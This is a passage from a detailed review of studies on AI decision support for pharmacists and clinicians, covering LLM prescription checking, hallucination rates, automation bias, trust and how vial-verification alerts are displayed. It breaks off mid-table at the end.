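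Ong and colleagues also report two F1 scores for pharmacists working with the model, 0.59 in the abstract and 0.49 in the results. The first is probably correct, because it follows from the sensitivity and the share of findings that were correct: 2 × 0.57 × 0.61 ÷ (0.57 + 0.61) = 0.59.

### More serious errors found, but fewer dosage errors

The model helped pharmacists most with errors that could cause serious harm. Pharmacists using it found 66% of these errors, compared with 52% for the model alone. Ong and colleagues describe the combined result as 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone, which implies that pharmacists alone found about 44%. The test included 29 serious errors, so pharmacists using the model found roughly six more than pharmacists alone.

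Dosage was the only category in which the pharmacists did worse with the model, finding 43% of the problems with it and 52% without it. This is worrying because dosage problems were among the three most common types in the test. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between hospitals and that Claude's general training did not guarantee that its guidelines were up to date. They also cite a study in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

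Using the model could make a pharmacist less accurate in two ways. If the model recommends a wrong dose, the pharmacist may adopt it instead of checking the hospital's protocol. If the model does not mention a dose, the pharmacist may assume the dose is correct. Both would be automation bias, but the published results do not separate them, and chance could also explain a drop in accuracy of this size.

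The same decline had appeared in an earlier version of the experiment. In *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave three junior pharmacists advice from GPT-4, which could look up detailed reference entries for each drug, called monographs. The team suspected that GPT-4 had trouble reading the dose tables in the monographs. That cannot explain the later result, because the pharmacists in that experiment used a version of Claude that had no monographs. The repeated decline makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two sets of cases probably overlap. A pharmacist using such a model should check every dose against the local protocol, including doses the model does not question.

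### Two ways to look up drug information

Retrieval means finding reference text and giving it to the model along with the question. The Singapore team divided each drug monograph into four sections: side effects and contraindications, the drug's class and mechanism, interactions, and dosing. Software converted the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It then did the same for each question and gave the model the 50 passages whose embeddings were closest to the question's.

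Retrieval improved four of the five models in the 2025 study, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 51% to 49%. That difference is negligible, and the team used Claude without retrieval. Ong and colleagues suggest that the search returned some irrelevant passages and that the model gave inconsistent advice when a passage conflicted with its training.

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 found 29.5% of the errors without retrieval, 35.5% with simple retrieval and 42.6% with a more elaborate version. But the elaborate version also produced many more false alarms, and only 32% of its findings were correct, compared with 41% for the simple version. The team chose the simple version for the pharmacists.

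Searching by similarity can also return text about the wrong drug. For example, the monographs for metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate share much of their wording, so a question about one could bring up dosing advice for the other.

The Shanghai system avoids this problem by looking up drugs by their codes. Liu and colleagues built a database of 583 entries from package inserts, the official information supplied with each medicine. Each entry lists a drug's approved uses, dosage, contraindications, interactions, and precautions for groups such as children or pregnant women. When a prescription arrives, the software finds the entry that exactly matches each drug's code and adds its text to the model's instructions. If no entry matches, the software flags the drug for the pharmacist to review manually.

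For example, a prescription coded for metoprolol succinate brings up the succinate insert, no matter how similar the tartrate insert is. But if the doctor selected succinate by mistake, the model can detect the error only if something else on the prescription, such as the diagnosis or the dose, does not fit succinate.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on hallucinations by running the same model on 213 prescriptions with and without the inserts. Two senior pharmacists looked for statements that contradicted the insert or established guidance.

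| Type of hallucination | Without inserts | With inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosing advice | 19 | – |
| Invented drug interaction | 16 | 8 |
| False approved use | 7 | – |
| Total | 42 (19.7% of prescriptions) | 10 (4.7%) |

The inserts removed most of the hallucinations, mainly those about doses and approved uses. Eight of the remaining ten concerned drug interactions. Each insert describes one drug, so the model still has to combine several inserts to judge a prescription with several drugs. Most of the remaining interaction errors occurred in prescriptions with more than two drugs.

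The comparison somewhat favours the model with inserts, because the judges used the same inserts to decide what was false. They also examined only the problems the model reported, so they did not count an invented reason for approving a prescription as a hallucination.

No study has compared the two methods on the same prescriptions. Exact lookup is the simpler choice for drug facts, since a prescription already identifies each drug. It would not find a hospital's guideline on frail patients, because the guideline has no drug code. A hospital that wanted both drug facts and guidelines would also need some form of search.

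### Routine outpatient prescriptions in Shanghai

The Shanghai team used Qwen3-14B, a small open model that ran on the hospital's own server, so no patient data left the building. They sampled 213 outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025, with a median of two drugs each. Two supervising pharmacists, who did not know what the model or the participants had found, judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty and identified 67 errors in them. In 51 cases the drug did not suit the diagnosis, in 11 the dose was wrong, and in five the prescription duplicated a treatment.

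The participants were two junior pharmacists with one to two years of experience. Each reviewed about half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with the model, with two weeks between the rounds. For every prescription, one pharmacist therefore worked alone and the other used the model.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prescriptions found (of 62) | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
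| Sound prescriptions left unflagged (of 151) | 142 (94%) | 136 (90%) | 146 (97%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | – | 1.12 minutes |

The gain in sensitivity is far too large to be due to chance. The small improvement in specificity over unaided review could be.

Review time also fell by half, but this excludes the 15 to 30 seconds the model took for each prescription, because the team had run it in advance. A pharmacy could do the same if the software started as soon as an order arrived. The pharmacists saved time because they no longer had to look up the inserts. They may also have spent less time on prescriptions without an alert, which would be risky if the model had missed something.

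### What the pharmacists did with 77 alerts

The model raised alerts on 77 prescriptions, and the pharmacists could accept or dismiss each one.

| | Accepted | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| False alarm | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 11 | 77 |

The pharmacists dismissed two thirds of the false alarms and accepted the rest. They also dismissed one correct alarm, and the prescription it flagged was the only faulty one they missed while using the model.

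Some of the accepted false alarms may have been real problems. The expert panel later re-reviewed prescriptions that it had approved but that a pharmacist or the model had flagged. It changed its mind about three, all of which the pharmacists had flagged both with and without the model. By the panel's revised judgments, the pharmacists wrongly accepted two alerts instead of five. This second review is weaker evidence because the panel knew that those prescriptions had been flagged.

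With the model's help, the pharmacists flagged 66 prescriptions, the same as the number of alerts they accepted, so they added none of their own. The model had already found all 62 faulty prescriptions. The study shows that junior pharmacists can filter out a sensitive model's false alarms, but it could not test whether they would catch an error that the model had missed. In Singapore, the model missed about half of the errors.

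Liu and colleagues recognise this risk. They recommend that pharmacists still review every prescription in full and that hospitals regularly audit prescriptions that received no alert.

### Why the two results differ

Pharmacists working alone performed about equally well in the two studies, finding 46% of the errors in Singapore and 55% of the faulty prescriptions in Shanghai. The models' results differed much more, with Claude finding 51% of the errors in Singapore and the much smaller Qwen model finding 100% of the faulty prescriptions in Shanghai. Most of that difference must therefore come from whatever made the Shanghai task so much easier for a model.

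One reason is the complexity of the cases. A reviewer has little to compare in a case with two drugs and one diagnosis. But a case with 13 drugs, a clinical note and several diseases can contain several errors, and the reviewer has to work out which facts affect which drug.

The types of error also differed. Three quarters of the errors in Shanghai were drugs that did not match the diagnosis. The model's input included the diagnosis and the insert's list of approved uses, so it could find the mismatch by comparing the two. The most common problems in Singapore were unsuitable doses, adverse reactions or contraindications, and interactions. To find these, a reviewer often has to check a drug against the patient's kidney function or other treatments.

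The Shanghai sample contained no confirmed interaction errors, so the 98% figure does not cover interactions, which were the subject of most of the model's remaining hallucinations. The system also had no laboratory results, allergies or earlier prescriptions, so it could not have found a dose that was too high only because the patient's kidneys were failing. The reference standard probably left out such errors too, because the data set lacked the facts needed to recognise them.

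The two studies also scored answers differently. In Shanghai, the main result depended on whether the reviewer correctly classified a prescription as faulty, while in Singapore the reviewer also had to propose a safe correction. The second task is harder. In the NHS study, a model flagged every patient with a problem but often recommended the wrong action. Package inserts are also the legal reference for prescribing in China, so the supervising pharmacists probably relied on the same text that the model received.

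The gain in Shanghai may have been larger because both pharmacists were in their first years of practice. Liu and colleagues expect senior staff to benefit less, but the Singapore study included only two senior pharmacists, too few to test this.

The Shanghai result is more relevant to an outpatient pharmacy that mostly handles short prescriptions, at least for errors that the insert can reveal, while the Singapore result is closer to the real task on a hospital ward. Newer models would probably find more of the Singapore errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but it is unclear whether they would also prevent the decline on doses.

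### A safety net for prescribers in Nairobi

Neither crossover study affected anyone's treatment. The best evidence from live care comes from prescribers rather than pharmacists, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

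AI Consult checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red message for a serious one. The clinician may ignore the yellow bell but must acknowledge the red message before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

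Penda originally considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. A pharmacist who calls a prescriber about an error faces the same difficulty, which is a good reason to check prescriptions before they are final as well as afterwards.

Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the AI group (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Treatment errors included errors in referrals, patient education and follow-up as well as prescribing, but wrong medications also became less common.

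Physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits when the tool's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% when it was red. The colours were useful for deciding which records to examine first, but a reviewer who skipped every green record would have missed many errors.

The tool had little effect until Penda worked on getting clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software recorded alerts in both groups but showed them only to clinicians in the AI group. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert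 fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

The gain came with longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In Shanghai, by contrast, the model saved pharmacists time by giving them information they would otherwise have looked up themselves.

The 12.7% figure warrants some caution. The physicians judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained a treatment error. OpenAI also funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians. Patients reported similar results in both groups, with 3.8% not feeling better after eight days in the AI group and 4.3% in the other.

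### Better treatment plans without a clear benefit to patients

A randomised trial at the same network soon tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

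Experts again rated the AI group's treatment plans more highly. But clinicians gave antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often with the tool (76% of the time) as without it (79%). The groups were small, and prescribing antibiotics for fever may be a hard habit to change.

The trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This time, Penda had added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why the sound advice had little effect.

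Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and accept harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version that gave advice only on request. In 115 visits (7.8%), the advice included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, so it affected the final record in 58% of the 115. Follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm as a result.

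The same clinicians often did not act on useful advice. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, but the tool helped to reduce the risk in only 118 of them. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing after receiving the advice. Letting a professional overrule the model therefore does not ensure that bad advice is rejected or that good advice is followed. The Shanghai pharmacists did much better, dismissing only one correct alert, but they were taking part in a study and had no patients waiting.

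### When clinicians stop using the tool

People may also use a tool less once the novelty wears off. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early test of Shaked, a system built on several language models, in a hospital emergency department. According to the summary in *Nature Medicine*, the hospital integrated the system safely, but clinicians used it steadily less over the four-week pilot.

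Shaked runs at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. It analyses patients' electronic records and recommends diagnoses and treatments to the doctor, according to the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*. Its developers are more positive than the pilot's result would suggest. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they say it has cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Those figures do not show whether doctors followed the treatment advice or whether it was correct.

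Clinicians' use of a language model does not always fall sharply after they first try it. In a one-month pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 18 of 28 senior hospital physicians used a model every day, while five stopped after trying it. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, the median number of requests clinicians reported per workday fell from two at the start to 1.5 at the end. Both studies involved general-purpose tools, so they are only a rough guide to how pharmacists would use a prescription checker.

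A tool that runs only on request cannot catch errors when staff don't use it. Clinicians used the earlier version of Penda's tool in only 47% of consultations over three months, although the share was rising. A pharmacy can avoid this problem by running the model on every prescription, as the Shanghai team did. The pharmacy would still need to track how often staff dismiss correct alerts, because Penda's clinicians could acknowledge a red warning and leave the treatment unchanged.

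## How AI advice changes a pharmacist's check of the pills

Pharmacists who check filled vials with an image model can also rely too heavily on its advice, which is called automation bias. Suppose a vial labelled as 40 mg paroxetine contains 30 mg tablets, but the software reports a match. The pharmacist may approve the vial despite noticing the wrong imprint, or may not look at the imprint at all.

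The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even though it clearly outperforms them. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that found this effect. A pharmacist who has just dealt with a false alarm might dismiss the next alarm even if it is correct.

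AI tools improve clinicians' decisions in some studies but not in others, often for unclear reasons (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*). The best evidence on checking pills comes from the Michigan group, which has tested its image model with practising pharmacists in two experiments.

### The trial with 30 pharmacists

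In the trial that Lester and colleagues published in 2025, 30 licensed US pharmacists each checked 200 vials on their own computers. They saw a photograph of each filled vial beside a reference image of the prescribed product and clicked "accept" or "reject". Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, in random order.

The researchers randomly gave half of the pharmacists black-box advice, which showed only the ticks and crosses for the pill's features. The other half received uncertainty-aware advice, which added the histogram of the model's 50 predictions. The histogram showed a single green bar when the predictions agreed and a spread of colours when they did not.

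At its normal accuracy of 98.5%, the model would have made only one or two errors in the pharmacists' 100 checks, so the researchers chose photographs on which it was right 79% of the time. The advice was correct in 82 of the 100 checks, because the software still rejected three misfills that the model had misidentified.

The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

| Situation | Checks per pharmacist | No help | Black-box advice | Uncertainty-aware advice |
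|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct fill, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Misfill, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfill, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Without help, the pharmacists accepted almost one in five misfilled vials, even though they worked in a quiet place with nothing else to do. People in the older simulated task caught between 88% and 94%. Checking from a photograph may be harder because the pharmacist cannot tip out the pills and turn them over.

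Correct advice helped the pharmacists catch more misfills, but false alarms led them to reject more correct fills. With black-box advice, for example, they accepted 81.2% of the correct fills that the AI rejected, compared with 94.6% of correct fills when they worked without AI advice. This is a less dangerous form of automation bias, because a needless rejection wastes time, while an accepted misfill can harm a patient.

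Black-box advice gave the highest overall accuracy, but that measure counts rejecting a good vial and accepting a misfill as equal mistakes. Pharmacists with uncertainty-aware advice rejected more good vials but caught more misfills, which is probably the better trade-off for patients.

They were also faster. Lester and colleagues list the decision times without labels, so the labels in this table rest on the assumption that the times follow the same order as the paper's charts.

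| Situation | Black-box advice | Uncertainty-aware advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI approves it | 5.08 seconds | 4.82 seconds |
| Correct fill, AI rejects it | 9.28 seconds | 7.61 seconds |
| Misfill, AI rejects it | 6.33 seconds | 5.41 seconds |
| Misfill, AI approves it | 7.72 seconds | 5.80 seconds |

Uncertainty-aware advice made pharmacists faster than they were without help, except when the AI raised a false alarm. Black-box advice did not save time in any situation.

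The comparison between advice and no help is less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds of advice, because both advice groups saw the same photographs but the checks without help used a different set, which may have been easier or harder. The researchers registered the trial in January 2025, according to a copy of the record on Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations. They had finished collecting data in May 2023, so the registration is not evidence that they chose the outcomes before seeing the results.

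### What the confidence display added

Each group had 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw two misfilled vials that the AI advised approving. Pharmacists made 25 of 30 decisions correctly with the histogram (83.3%) and 23 of 30 without it (76.7%). Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists from such advice, but a difference of two decisions could easily be chance.

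The histogram also gave no warning in these cases. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* and report that the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved a misfill. Dropout cannot reveal this kind of error, in which the AI gives a wrong answer with high certainty. If the histogram protected the pharmacists at all, it must have been by making them more careful in general.

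The 22 misfills that the AI correctly rejected provide better evidence. Pharmacists with black-box advice overruled the AI and accepted about 27 of 330 such vials, while those with the histogram accepted about 13. For 16 of the 22 misfills, the histogram was spread out and had several colours. One pharmacist said this was a useful signal to slow down.

It is harder to explain why the histogram group rejected so many good vials that the AI had correctly approved. This group rejected about 53 of 900 such vials, while the black-box group rejected about seven. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram created doubt and made pharmacists cautious. But the histogram for these vials was always a solid green bar, which should have reassured them. General caution also does not explain why the histogram group rejected fewer good vials than the black-box group when the AI raised false alarms.

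The two groups may have differed from the start. Pharmacists who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average, and five of them worked in hospitals, compared with one in the black-box group. Each group's results without help would show whether one was already stricter, but the paper combines them.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an experiment outside pharmacy, showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but barely improved their decisions. One likely reason was that people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Pharmacists may have the same problem, since they and the image model both confuse tablets that look alike. With a low-confidence warning, the pharmacist knows which vial to check but may still be unable to identify the tablet from the photograph. In a real pharmacy, the pharmacist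 could open the vial and read the imprint.

### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used the pharmacists' webcams to track their eyes during the trial. Without AI advice, pharmacists looked at the reference image first in 74% of checks. With either kind of advice, they looked first at the ticks and crosses in about 42% of checks, so they often knew the AI's verdict before they examined the pills.

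Pharmacists still examined the pills when they had AI advice. They looked at the photograph of the vial an average of 4.4 times per check without help, 4.3 times with black-box advice and 5.1 times with the histogram. This is some evidence against the most worrying form of automation bias, in which people stop checking altogether. However, the AI's advice was the last thing they looked at in 32% of checks with black-box advice and 65% with the histogram.

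Pharmacists spent a median of 1.3 seconds looking at the photograph of the vial when the AI's advice was wrong and 0.8 seconds when it was right. They may have noticed that the advice conflicted with what they saw, or the photographs the model got wrong may also have been harder for people.

The two analyses lead to different recommendations. Tsai and colleagues prefer the simple ticks and crosses, because the histogram made pharmacists spend longer on the photograph and may overload them. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram, because pharmacists using it were faster overall and caught more misfills. They may disagree about time partly because Tsai and colleagues excluded checks with unusually long viewing times. Their data set contains 2,449 of the 3,000 checks without AI help and 2,756 of the 3,000 with it.

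The number of misfills caught is the more important result, and it favours showing the AI's confidence in some form. A histogram may not be the best form, though. One pharmacist thought it would be too much for people less comfortable with statistics, while another was sceptical at first but quickly came to trust it after seeing more examples.

### What the results would mean for 10,000 vials

The trial contained far more misfills and AI errors than a real pharmacy would. To estimate the effect in practice, suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 vials, 100 of them are wrong, and the AI gives correct advice on 98.5% of both good and misfilled vials. The AI would then reject 98.5 misfills and approve 1.5. It would approve about 9,751 good vials and reject about 149.

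If pharmacists responded to each kind of advice as they did in the trial, the missed misfills with black-box advice would be:

98.5 × 8.2% + 1.5 × 23.3% = 8.4

The same calculation gives the other results.

| | Misfills missed | Good vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19 | 535 |
| Black-box advice | 8 | 106 |
| Uncertainty-aware advice | 4 | 596 |

Black-box advice reduces both misfills and needless rejections. For every 10,000 prescriptions, adding the histogram prevents about four more misfills but causes about 490 more needless rejections, or roughly 113 for each extra misfill caught. The average US community pharmacy would take about eight weeks to fill that many prescriptions, so staff would recheck about 60 more vials a week. That extra work seems reasonable to keep four wrong medicines from patients, if a recheck only means opening the vial.

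When misfills are rarer, the histogram leads to more extra rejections for each additional misfill it prevents. At the 0.23% rate that the North Dakota pharmacies reported, it would prevent only one more misfill for about 490 extra rejections. A pharmacy might therefore prefer to show the model's confidence only for medicines that are dangerous if confused.

In this example, almost all the missed misfills are vials the AI had correctly rejected. With black-box advice, pharmacists would overrule the AI's correct rejection of about eight misfills and follow its wrong approval of less than one. Automation bias therefore causes only a small share of the missed misfills. A pharmacy would gain more by getting staff to open every vial the AI rejects than by warning them against trusting its approvals.

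### Why pharmacists may behave differently at work

These estimates assume, probably wrongly, that pharmacists would treat a 98.5% accurate tool the same way as the 79% accurate one in the trial. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, gave 577 people a diagram-making AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw it make more errors. Making diagrams is a very different task from checking pills, but the result suggests that pharmacists would rely more on the 98.5% accurate tool. They would then follow more of its correct advice and more of its rare wrong approvals.

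In the trial, 2 of the AI's 62 approvals were wrong, so a careful pharmacist had some reason to double-check them. In the example with 10,000 vials, only one or two of about 9,750 approvals would be wrong. A pharmacist could work for weeks without finding a wrong approval and might stop looking for them.

Rejections, however, would be less reliable than in the trial, where 22 of 38 (58%) were correct. In the example, 40% would be correct, and with a misfill rate of 0.23%, only 13% would be. A pharmacist who has opened six vials in a row and found nothing wrong may only glance at the seventh. Pharmacists could therefore overrule a larger share of correct rejections than in the trial, and so miss more misfills.

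The pharmacists also learned after each check with AI advice whether their decision had been correct. At work, they usually find out about an accepted misfill only if the patient or a colleague notices it, so they have much less chance to learn when the model is wrong. The median session lasted 59 minutes, whereas pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their working time on verification, according to studies cited by Lester and colleagues. People become less alert during long, repetitive tasks, so AI advice might help more at the end of a shift, when pharmacists miss more errors on their own, but they might also be more willing to accept its recommendations without question.

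### How trust rises and falls

After each check with AI advice, the pharmacists rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. Those with the histogram reported more trust at the end of the trial. The evidence for this is weak, because Kim, Marshall and colleagues tested only for an increase (p = 0.04). A test for a difference in either direction would have given about p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Average trust over the whole block was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

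Trust matters partly because pharmacists who trust AI decision support are more willing to use it, as *Beyond willingness* reports. But more trust is not always better, and ideally it would match how reliable the advice is in each case.

When the AI correctly rejected a misfill, trust rose among pharmacists with black-box advice but fell among those with the histogram. The histogram was usually spread out for these vials, which showed low confidence in the identification and made the pharmacists doubt the tool. One said that "a bunch of colors" made them trust it even less. The histogram group still followed the advice to reject the vial more often than the black-box group did, so lower reported trust does not necessarily mean that people will ignore a tool. Training could explain that a spread-out histogram is a reason to open the vial.

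Errors affect trust much more than successes do. In a later experiment, published in 2026, Kim and colleagues found that trust fell by an average of about 16 points after an AI error and rose by about 3 after correct advice. At that rate, it would take about five correct answers to make up for one error. A tool that is right 98.5% of the time gives about 66 correct answers for each wrong one, so trust should have time to recover between errors. However, an error may shock pharmacists more when the tool is almost always right. In the experiment, the changes in trust became smaller as pharmacists gained experience with the tool.

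### Advice before or after the decision

The 2026 experiment mainly tested the timing of AI advice. Fifty licensed US pharmacists each checked 100 vials without help, 100 with advice on the screen from the start, and 100 with advice that appeared only if they disagreed with the AI. In the last case, the pharmacist first clicked "accept" or "reject". If the AI disagreed, the pharmacist then saw a prompt to confirm or change the decision.

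Pharmacists who see the AI's advice before they decide may anchor on it. If the advice comes afterward, they may defend the decision they have already made, and a false alarm interrupts correct work.

A mistake in the paper's table makes it unclear at first which AI errors reduced trust the most. Each pharmacist saw 16 false alarms per block, so there should be about 800 false-alarm observations. But for the condition with advice shown first, the table lists 76 observations for false alarms and 800 for misfills the AI approved. Either the labels or the counts must be in the wrong rows. If the labels are wrong, approved misfills reduced trust the most, and if the counts are wrong, false alarms did.

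The error is almost certainly in the paper's counts rather than its labels. The paper gives a standard deviation of 15.2 points for the size of all trust changes when advice appeared only on disagreement. Swapping the counts reproduces that figure, while swapping the labels gives about 10.6. The next table therefore keeps the paper's labels.

| What the AI did | Advice shown first | Advice only on disagreement |
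|---|---|---|
| Approved a correct fill | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rejected a misfill | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Rejected a correct fill | −16.0 | −17.8 |
| Approved a misfill | −12.8 | −9.6 |

False alarms reduced trust the most with either timing, and slightly more when advice appeared only on disagreement. The largest drop (18.1 points) came when a false alarm contradicted a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a vial. The overall difference between the timings was statistically significant, but at less than two points on a 100-point scale, it is too small to determine how a pharmacy should set up its software.

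The earlier trial found the opposite. Pharmacists lost more trust when the AI approved a misfill than when it raised a false alarm. One pharmacist said false alarms mattered less because the AI should be "a cautionary tool". In both experiments, each pharmacist saw only about two approved misfills per block, so it remains unclear which error reduces trust more.

Kim and colleagues warn that frequent false interruptions could make pharmacists too sceptical. In the experiment, the AI interrupted about 22% of checks, and 81% of those interruptions were wrong, largely because the AI's accuracy had been reduced. If pharmacists made the same first decisions with the 98.5% accurate model and 1% of vials were misfilled, there would be about 490 interruptions in 10,000 checks, and about 350 of them would be correct. Most of the correct interruptions would be for properly filled vials that the pharmacist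 had rejected, and only about nine would be for misfills that the pharmacist had accepted.

The counts also show that, before seeing any advice, the pharmacists were correct about 95% of the time and caught about 90% of the misfills. In the earlier trial, pharmacists without help caught 81%. The difference may come from the photographs or the participants, but there is no sign that expecting the software to catch mistakes made pharmacists careless. The best comparison would be with the same pharmacists' checks without help, which the paper leaves out because its subject is trust in the AI.

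For the same reason, the paper does not report whether either timing led to better final decisions. The trial was also designed to measure accuracy and task time, according to its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*. The registration lists 68 participants, 18 more than the paper analyses.

Studies of other professions conflict on whether AI advice works better before or after people make their own judgement. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely changed their minds once they had formed their own opinion. Lester and colleagues cite a third study that compared three arrangements. All three improved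 people's decisions, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation.

When the AI gives its advice only after the pharmacist has decided, it cannot influence that decision, so the two checks stay independent. That advantage disappears if the pharmacist routinely clicks "confirm" when the message appears. A pharmacy could require staff to open the vial before they overrule the AI's advice to reject it.

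### What pharmacists asked for

The Michigan group designed its display with eight pharmacists in three rounds of online focus groups between September 2021 and July 2022. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pharmacists go through a mental checklist when they verify a vial. They wanted the AI to check the same items and show the result for each, which led to the ticks and crosses. One pharmacist did not want to have to guess whether the software had checked the strength.

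They also asked for information to help them resolve a mismatch. If the vial contained the wrong medicine, they wanted the software to identify it and show a picture. They wanted to know which product the model was most likely to confuse with the prescribed one. Especially for white tablets, they wanted to enlarge the imprint, see the pills from several angles or spread them on a tray. Several of these requests concern the cases where the model does worst, such as two strengths of one drug or a few stray tablets in a vial.

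The pharmacists did not want a stream of pop-ups or a synthetic voice announcing errors. They disagreed about whether the AI should show its confidence as a percentage. Some worried that colleagues would interpret the same number differently, while others wanted to know how likely the identification was to be right.

The finished prototype included a picture of the product the model ranked second most likely. It also showed a yellow "unsure" status for low-confidence predictions, and the pharmacists liked the idea of having an "unsure" button of their own. The experiments tested neither the picture nor the button. Participants had to accept or reject every vial, so some of the needless rejections may have come from pharmacists who only wanted a closer look. An "unsure" button would separate those cases from vials the pharmacist believed were wrong.

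Another suggestion was to test the system with deliberate errors so that users could learn how far to trust it. A pharmacy could continue such tests after installing the software by occasionally adding a photograph of a known misfill to the queue. The tests would show whether staff still catch misfills, including ones the AI approves, and give them feedback they do not get from ordinary work. Staff would have to make sure that no test vial reached a patient.

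The focus groups also anticipated both mistakes that the experiments later looked for. One pharmacist said they would switch the system off if a wrong medicine went out. Others feared that colleagues would check less carefully once the AI had approved the pills.

Zheng and colleagues asked the pharmacists to compare three ways of working. In the first, the AI checks in the background and alerts the pharmacist only if its result differs from theirs. The group expected this to be accurate but to save no time. In the second, the AI checks first and the pharmacist makes the final decision, which the group thought would be faster. In the third, the AI approves vials by itself and refers them to a pharmacist only when its confidence is low. Some pharmacists were uncomfortable with not seeing every prescription, but the group recognised that this might be the future of pharmacy.

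Most preferred to have the AI handle low-risk medicines and a pharmacist check the high-risk ones and any vial with a low-confidence result. They could not agree on how to measure the risk of a wrong medicine or how confident the AI should be before it could approve a vial alone.

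## Deciding which prescriptions a person must check

A pharmacy that uses AI can have a pharmacist check every prescription, only the ones the AI flags, or only a sample afterwards. In Utah, two companies are testing AI that renews or issues prescriptions while physicians reduce their oversight in stages.

### Four ways to divide the work

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy receives 10,000 prescriptions, and 100 are faulty. The AI flags 90 of the faulty ones and mistakenly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. A pharmacist working alone would find 80 of the faulty prescriptions and reject no sound ones. The pharmacist and the AI miss errors independently. The pharmacist wrongly dismisses one in ten of the AI's correct flags.

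| What the pharmacist does | Faulty prescriptions missed | Work |
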